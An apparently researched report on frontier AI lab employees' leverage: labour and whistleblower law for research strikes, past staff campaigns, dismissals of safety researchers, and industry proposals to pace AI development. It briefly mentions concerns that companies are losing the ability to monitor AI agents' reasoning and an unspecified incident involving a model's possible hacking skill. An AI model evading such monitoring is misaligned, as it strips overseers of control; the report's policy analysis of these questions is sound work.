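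The main test of section 502 came from a Tennessee factory that made ammunition from depleted uranium, which is mildly radioactive and can damage the kidneys. Its roughly 100 unionized workers walked out in May 1981, after inspectors had repeatedly found faults in the factory's dust control. The NLRB's *TNS, Inc. and Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union, AFL–CIO* (1999) set four conditions for slow-acting dangers such as this. The workers must honestly believe that conditions are abnormally dangerous, the belief must be one of their reasons for stopping work, objective evidence must support it, and the danger must pose an immediate threat to their health or safety. The Board found that the uranium workers met all four. Later tests had shown that 52% of employees had at least one urine sample with uranium above the level that required notice under the factory's own standard.

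The workers still lost in *TNS, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2002). The Sixth Circuit accepted the Board's four conditions but found too little objective evidence of danger. Shortly before the walkout, inspectors had reported no imminent threat. The court also refused to make the company pay after the Board had taken 17 years over the case. By then, 21 years had passed since the walkout.

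AI researchers would have a harder time. They fear what a future model might do to everybody, and their own offices are no more dangerous than anyone else's. They would also have to show an immediate threat, which is hard if they are worried about the model after next. The legal basis of the test has also weakened. The Sixth Circuit accepted it only because courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a rule the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

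Staff who strike over a hazard in their own building may not need section 502. The Eighth Circuit held in *National Labor Relations Board v. Tamara Foods, Inc* (1982) that section 7 alone protected workers who walked out over ammonia fumes.

### When staff at two companies refuse the same work

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at rival companies to agree on what they will refuse to build. Companies that made such an agreement would risk breaking antitrust law, but Congress has given workers an exemption. The Supreme Court explained in 1941 that the exemption applies only if a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement.

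*Allen Bradley v. Local 3*, from 1945, shows how a union can lose its antitrust exemption. Local 3 represented electricians in New York City. It got contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members, and those manufacturers to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed its members. Wages and prices rose, and manufacturers from elsewhere lost the New York market. The Supreme Court held that the union could have fought for much of this on its own, but that the exemption did not cover joining businesses in a scheme to control the market.

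If researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to refuse the same work, and both companies objected, the researchers would look like a union acting alone. If executives at both companies quietly encouraged the refusal because they wanted a truce they couldn't legally sign, the case would look a lot like *Allen Bradley*. Alexander acknowledges this danger, but it undercuts his argument to staff who trust their employers, which is that organising would give a well-meaning company more options. The more a company uses its staff in this way, the weaker their exemption becomes.

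Under *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a 1965 Supreme Court case, a union may seek the same terms from every employer, but it may not promise one employer that it will impose those terms on the others. OpenAI's staff therefore couldn't safely win a slowdown by guaranteeing their managers that Anthropic would have to accept one too. Whether the labor exemption from antitrust law applies also depends on the agreement's purpose. Protecting researchers' jobs plainly serves the workers' own interest, while refusing to build a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor mostly serves the public's. Without the exemption, a court would judge the agreement under ordinary antitrust law. The agreement might still be legal, but a losing defendant can owe three times the damage.

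If a union at Google struck to make Google stop selling computing power to Anthropic, it would probably be breaking the ban on secondary strikes, which target a company's business partners. Political motives are no defence. When American dockers refused to unload Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Supreme Court ruled that their boycott was illegal. The Board's lawyers must seek a quick injunction when they find reasonable cause to believe that a union is running a secondary strike. Alexander is relaxed about actions on the edge of the law because a court case might last longer than it takes to build general AI. That may be true of an antitrust suit, but a court could stop a secondary strike within weeks.

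These rules might apply to an informal staff group even if it doesn't call itself a union. In the Vencare case, an administrative judge found that the therapists' small group was a labour organisation, although the appeals court didn't need to decide the point.

### Google DeepMind and British law

Google DeepMind is based in London, where staff voted in May to unionise. British law on a research strike differs from American law in that it protects partial refusals of work but is stricter about the reason for them.

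In Britain, a union can call a lawful strike only over a "trade dispute" between workers and their own employer, and only after winning a secret ballot and giving notice. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cut the notice from 14 days to ten. It also provides for repealing the rule that at least half of eligible members must vote. If the union follows these steps, the employer can't fairly dismiss people for taking part. Union members who stop work without their union's backing generally can't claim unfair dismissal, so a spontaneous walkout like the one in Baltimore would be much riskier in London.

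A union can call a strike without the employer's recognition. Recognition matters for bargaining, and a union that wins it through the legal procedure can make the employer negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but nothing else. To start that procedure, a union has traditionally needed to sign up a tenth of the workers it wants to represent. This may explain why a Meta employee in London, interviewed for *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), said organisers there needed only 500 people, which would be a tenth of a workforce of 5,000.

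A trade dispute must be wholly or mainly about employment matters, such as terms and conditions, dismissals or the division of work. In 1977 broadcasting staff who opposed apartheid threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal decided this wasn't a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. A judge in the House of Lords later rejected the idea that a union could turn a political dispute into a trade dispute so easily. But in 2003 the House of Lords accepted that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil had a trade dispute, because they disagreed with the school about what their job required.

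DeepMind researchers who refused to train a stronger model could make the same argument about their own duties. However, the teachers objected to the pupil's effect on their working lives. If the researchers' main complaint was the risk to humanity, a judge would probably find their dispute closer to the BBC case. A strike over the automation of their own jobs would be legally safer, as it would be in America.

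Refusing only some duties, as in a research strike, causes much less legal trouble in Britain. Unions ballot members separately on "action short of a strike", and a properly run ballot protects those who take part. Google could refuse the partial work and pay them nothing. It could also move projects to California. British law bans strikes in support of another company's staff, so DeepMind's researchers could join a general strike only if they had their own dispute with their employer.

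### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower law protects disclosing information but not stopping work. It still matters to strikers because a strike over safety is more convincing if staff can reveal what worries them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

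The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who notices something alarming while making a model more capable may have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. This is a serious gap because much of what people fear about AI is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover reports of dangers as well as crimes. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

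Anthropic's staff gained some protection when its shares began trading in November, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law might cover an employee who reported that the company had told investors its models were safe while hiding evidence that they weren't. In Britain, workers can report a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law, and a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from making a protected disclosure.

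These laws don't help much if the company finds another excuse to fire the whistleblower. Alexander warns that companies check who has been opening a leaked document unusually often, and that people commonly give themselves away by complaining internally before they go outside the company. He recommends first getting advice from Psst, a nonprofit that provides lawyers for worried tech workers.

### What strikers could lose

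AI companies pay their staff largely in shares that vest gradually, usually over about four years. Someone with an $8 million grant who lost her job after the first year would lose $6 million, assuming equal instalments and a steady share price. If she kept her job but vesting stopped for three months, $500,000 would be delayed. If she was dismissed illegally, she could ask for compensation for her loss. A 2022 decision entitles workers to compensation for all direct and foreseeable financial harm, but Carey also wants to challenge that decision.

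Confidentiality terms make it harder to organise. Employees may discuss their working conditions with each other, but section 7 doesn't give them a right to publish trade secrets, and OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October for leaking. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an official to report a suspected violation of the law. The Board also decided in 2023 that it is illegal for an employer merely to offer a severance agreement that requires an employee to give up section 7 rights. That decision still stands, but it is on Carey's list too.

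Foreign staff risk the most if they are dismissed. Striking doesn't by itself violate the terms of an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, but someone who loses the job normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A sixth therapist at the nursing home dropped out of the protest because he was worried about his immigration status. At Google, the Alphabet Workers Union is asking for protections for employees on visas. Any group that wants researchers to strike would probably need to offer them an immigration lawyer as well as a strike fund.

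## What AI lab staff have done so far, and what it changed

By early December 2026, no strike over safety at a frontier AI company was publicly known. Staff had signed petitions, resigned publicly, given money to their employers' political opponents and begun to form a union. They had some success in changing how companies used their models and spent money on politics, but there is much less evidence that they slowed training.

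### The physicists' pledge

Scientists have refused work on political grounds before. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme Reagan announced two years earlier. They thought that a reliable shield was impossible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. By May 1986, about 6,500 academics had signed, including more than half the professors in the top 20 US physics departments.

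The programme went ahead anyway. Most of its money went to weapons laboratories and defence contractors, and plenty of university researchers still applied for the rest. Congress regularly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for. The pledge may have contributed to that, though more by showing legislators how many experts doubted the shield would work than by depriving the programme of researchers. AI companies should find a refusal harder to work around, because they employ the people who would be refusing.

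### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had more direct power over Project Maven, a 2018 military project that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage for the Pentagon. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms.

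Early that year, a much smaller group of nine Google engineers had already refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would have kept government data physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed it to win more sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature after hearing the engineers' objections. This is probably the closest precedent for a research strike.

But the Pentagon kept Maven, because Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the contract, as Lovely notes. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that Maven has helped to choose targets in the Iran war. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. The company removed it from its website in February 2025, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

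Later campaigns at Google did worse. In 2024 employees protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google fired 28 of them at first, and Lovely puts the eventual total at 50. Early in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon anyway.

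Maven may have been easier to stop because it was small. Google's managers told staff in 2018 that it was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed they hoped for much more later.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and Curi reports that the company's researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared the researchers' objections, so it's hard to know how much the staff influenced the refusal.

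### The letter that brought Altman back

The most successful threat by AI staff was meant to reinstate a chief executive, not to slow AI. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit in protest. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back both men. About 95% signed, according to *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

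Fortune (2023) attributed the board's defeat to the threat of a brain drain. Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, so the threat was believable and the staff risked very little by making it. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors also wanted Altman back.

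Researchers who went on strike to slow AI would have few of these advantages. Their shares might lose value if they won, and investors would mostly oppose them. The staff in 2023 could threaten to move to another company because they wanted to continue their work, but strikers who accepted a rival's job offer would undermine their own goal, since their research would continue there.

The case also suggests that giving staff more power would not necessarily make a company more cautious. OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the staff forced most of them out.

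### The union drive at Google DeepMind

*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff in London launched a bid in May 2026 to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI lab. In the vote, 98% were in favour, but only existing members of the Communication Workers Union could take part, so Google was technically right to say that its staff as a whole had not voted to unionise.

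The staff wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore the pledge it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Union members talked of research strikes on core products such as the Gemini models. One developer told The National that staff would "discuss" such strikes if Google kept ignoring them (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Hundreds of staff had already signed petitions without getting a proper answer.

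On 19 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reported that the two sides had 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee to force recognition.

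Union recognition was still undecided more than six months later. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that staff would vote soon. If more voted yes than no, the union would negotiate for about 1,200 people in the London office. The organisers hoped more than half would vote.

Winning the vote may not get the staff what they want. Google has described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), and it argues that the union couldn't make it negotiate over military contracts. British law supports Google on this, so the staff would still have to rely on threatening to withhold work, and they seem some way from carrying out that threat. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who helped with the union drive before resigning over military contracts, told Steinhorn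 that AI companies could not afford a strike, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

A research strike at DeepMind would slow work on Gemini while it lasted. But the union has not demanded slower AI, so Google could end the strike by giving up military work and then develop Gemini as fast as before.

The campaign may already have won a smaller concession. When Liguori left, she published her employment contract, which forbade her from ever expressing a negative opinion of DeepMind. She and the organisers told Steinhorn that the company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff. They naturally credit the campaign, and their claim is plausible because OpenAI dropped a similar condition for departing staff in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign it and the press found out.

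### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The July 2026 petition directly addressed the speed of AI development but did not ask any company to slow down at the time. It said that the world lacked the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and it asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

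More than 1,200 people had signed by the day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

The number of signers later reached at least 1,386. One of them, Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). That would mean a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. If Trask's estimate of 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is right, the share was closer to 5%, and slightly lower without the signers from Meta.

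The signers didn't threaten to do anything if the government ignored them. Some were people a strike would target, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and his counterpart at Meta. Their support made it harder for politicians to dismiss the petition as the complaint of a few unhappy engineers, but it also shows that the petition put little pressure on management.

Ten days after the petition appeared, OpenAI restricted work on Astra. This is perhaps the best candidate for an example of staff affecting training itself. In September, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) described training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to growing concern, including the petition. OpenAI itself cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible skill at hacking, either of which would have been a sufficient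 reason to stop. The incident also prompted the petition, so the petition and the restriction would have come close together even if the petition had not influenced OpenAI.

The halt was short, whatever caused it. On 28 August, exactly a month after the petition came out, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

### Coxon and the resignations that followed

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in early September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's had but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

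Unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee models, wrote that the company's senior employees were more worried than its junior ones. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one employee remarked in a group chat that Coxon "took the group chat public".

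Staff at several companies then asked top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, six people told the newspaper. Within days, Altman told employees that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. The timing suggests that Coxon and his colleagues affected what the executives said in public, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. Amodei had already signed the July petition, and Altman had written about grievous harm from AI in 2023.

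A few others followed Coxon. Mowshowitz reported that Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already moving too fast. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team in late September and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic.

These departures can hardly have slowed research directly. If the three largest companies only doubled their combined staff in a year, the low end of recent growth, they would add about 70 people a day. Coxon's resignation mattered because the public listened to him. After he resigned, new members rushed to join PauseAI UK and Congress suddenly took an interest. He might not have had that effect if he had quietly gone on strike.

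Other staff wanted to use their influence without resigning. Two days after Coxon's announcement spread, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It began as an informal side project and aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people thinking of leaving also ask what leverage they would have if they stayed.

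Some of those commitments can require a pause in development. In its safety policy, OpenAI promised to pause development of any model that reached its "critical" level of risk until it had better controls, and several outside experts thought the models in the Hugging Face incident might have reached that level. Staff who demanded only that OpenAI follow its own rules could therefore end up demanding a pause.

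### Brockman's $25 million

Lab staff had their clearest success of 2026 over political spending. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been a major backer of Leading the Future, the AI industry's political network. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised it. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee set up partly to oppose the network. The committee supports candidates who want stricter safety rules for frontier AI.

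By the end of September, Brockman had dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, more than a hundred times what the seven employees had donated to the other side. Based on internal messages, Lovely (2026) credits staff with the reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

Staff don't seem to have threatened a strike, and they may not have needed to. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to supporting some of it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

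OpenAI agrees that its staff argue about policy but says that its positions ultimately depend on how its technology progresses. Curi's sources also said that executives had adapted to the political backlash against AI. This could explain the timing of Brockman's decision. His employees had opposed the network since at least July, but he cancelled the donation only after voters and senators had become much more worried about AI in September. Staff may have succeeded because public concern had made their argument more pressing.

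The effect on the pace of AI is indirect. Leading the Future had already announced more than $100 million in backing. The absence of the $25 million might help a few candidates who favour regulation win, and they might then vote for laws that slow development.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed safety team members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. Not long before, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. He had been the main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

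OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that each gave a different account. Korbak said a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which had been his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni understood that the company was accusing him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

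On 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had leaked information about Astra to the press. They wrote that they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

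Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach, and it may have legal reasons for keeping quiet. The researchers have an interest in their own version. They may also have broken a real rule that OpenAI would have forgiven in someone less troublesome. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, partly because of the earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board.

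The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it meant to act.

The dismissals probably made collective action harder. According to a commentator he quotes, the three had been central to the July petition and to a campaign for a common standard on monitoring models across rival labs. That campaign was similar to the joint refusals Scott Alexander later proposed. The dismissals also suggest that scarcity protects safety researchers less than Alexander hopes. A company that loses a top capabilities researcher may fall behind, but losing a safety researcher may not delay its next model at all.

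Mishkin responded by telling lab staff that it was "a great time to pace" and that they should take a long lunch. She was presumably joking, but it was one of the few public suggestions that anyone work less.

### Why staff have won mostly small concessions

Companies gave way most readily when it cost them little. Google could easily do without Maven's $9 million, and Brockman kept his $25 million. Delaying a frontier model is far more expensive. The company could lose its lead and its shares could fall in value, including those held by the staff who asked for the delay.

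The known cases are a biased sample, though the bias could go either way. The DeepMind organisers look back to Maven, while fewer people remember the petitions that executives ignored, which makes staff look more powerful than they are. But some successes go unreported, as when a researcher quietly talks a manager out of a project. The public learned about the nine Google engineers only because somebody told the press.

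Tech workers can stop work together. On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out for part of the day over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Only a week later, Google stopped forcing individual harassment complaints into private arbitration, which was another fairly easy concession for it to make.

Nobody has tried a strike to slow training, so it isn't certain to fail, but the numbers are discouraging. At most a tenth of frontier lab staff signed a petition that didn't ask anyone to stop work, and presumably far fewer would risk their jobs and shares by striking. Even if everyone who signed walked out, the companies would barely slow down unless the strikers included many of the best researchers.

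## Slowdowns agreed between companies

The leading AI companies could agree to slow down much sooner than a legislature could force them to, because a few executives decide when each big training run begins. Protesters and worried staff often ask for this, usually as a conditional pause. As of early December 2026, the companies had no such agreement, although OpenAI and Anthropic had each held back some of their own work.

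### How a conditional pause works

Whether a conditional promise leads to a pause can depend on its wording. If four companies each promise to stop training once the other three have stopped, all four can go on for years without breaking their word, because none of them has to stop first. If each instead promises to stop on 1 March as long as the other three have signed the same promise by then, the four signatures commit them all to stop on that date. Crowdfunding sites use a similar rule when they charge backers only if pledges reach a target.

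Any company on the list can still prevent the pause by refusing to sign. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of signing, requiring only four signatures would raise the chance of a pause from 59% to 92%, but a company that didn't sign could then take the lead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's conditional statement in June "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of Anthropic's rivals will always refuse.

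An agreement between fewer companies is easier to reach but leaves more competitors outside, most obviously the Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. If the American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Limits on compute or automated research would therefore shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. This suggests that American companies could pause without China for a while, though not indefinitely.

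The companies also have to agree on what to stop. If they halt only large training runs, they can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning, and if they halt only releases, they can keep using new models internally. They must also agree on when to start again. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive before anyone has solved the safety problem. A safety milestone avoids this, but somebody has to decide when the companies have reached it, and companies eager to resume are poor judges of that.

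### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once voluntarily halted some of their own experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or insert DNA from animal viruses into them.

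The moratorium lasted about seven months and, as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it, including those outside the United States. In February 1975 around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced it with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

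Scientists gave up fairly little by observing the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They could continue most of their research, and they knew roughly when the halt would end because the letter proposing it had called for a conference early the following year. Few laboratories could do the work, and they depended on public grants. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. People became less careful once there was something to gain. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe.

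The moratorium didn't stop secret work either. Around the same time, the Soviet government was setting up a covert biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The epidemics that people feared never happened, so some biologists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought the precautions had been unnecessary.

A pause in frontier AI would be much harder to arrange. AI companies earn their money from the models they would be delaying, and nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent of a sealed laboratory would be.

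### What company leaders have offered

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while its competitors carried on.

In September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan to slow the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the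 rate of progress, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them wouldn't prevent recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

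Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The companies have since let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found that they were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

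On 29 September Amodei, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four measures: controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may build. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that nobody has settled who will choose the auditors. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* fairly criticises the companies for signing up to less than they had publicly demanded that month.

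Altman and Brockman made their own proposal on 30 November. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal includes no number, date or enforcement body.

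Amodei's second essay, published the same day, emphasized the law more. He wants Congress to require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build its successors. A regulator could also forbid companies from training or deploying models above a certain capability level without suitable safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

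### What changed in training

The companies' actions so far are much smaller than their proposals.

| Action in 2026 | Length | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, from February | About 4 months | Release |
| OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on upcoming models, after the Hugging Face incident | 2 weeks | One stage of training |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models, in September | Not published | Training and evaluation |
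| Anthropic postponed its next base model, from November to January | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining |
| Anthropic stopped using each new frontier model for capabilities research at first | 14 days per model | Automated research |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic says that no incident caused the delay and that it is using the time to improve security and alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue.

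Anthropic's own scores give a rough estimate of the progress lost in a six-week delay. The company uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 175.8 in August and 186.3 in November. At that pace, six weeks of progress is about five points. The loss should be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing base models. Its November model was also 6.9 points ahead of its best released model, so the public may not notice any delay.

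The 14-day rule is probably even less of a burden. New internal models appeared in August, September and November, so the rule would apply between a quarter and half of the time. During those days, researchers could still use the previous model, so they would lose only the new model's improvements over it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be more restrictive. At the recent rate, the next model would often be ready before the wait was over, and the AI used to build new models would always be at least one generation behind the latest.

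Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining, and no outsider is known to be checking the 14 days. The Tech Trenches post notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. That earlier disclosure makes the delay less of a new concession, but it also makes the delay more believable because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

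### Choosing a yardstick

To agree on a limit, companies need something to measure. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. For each token (a word or part of one) in a text the model hasn't seen, researchers record the probability *p* the model gave to the token that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

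In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives GPT-3.5 a score of about 0.99 on the company's own code. Models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Before crossing the limit he proposes, developers might have to replace the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. They might reach that limit soon. OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732, down from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and another drop of that size would bring the score almost to 0.70.

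In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's in return, but he thinks loss would be a poor limit on its own. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's older models.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

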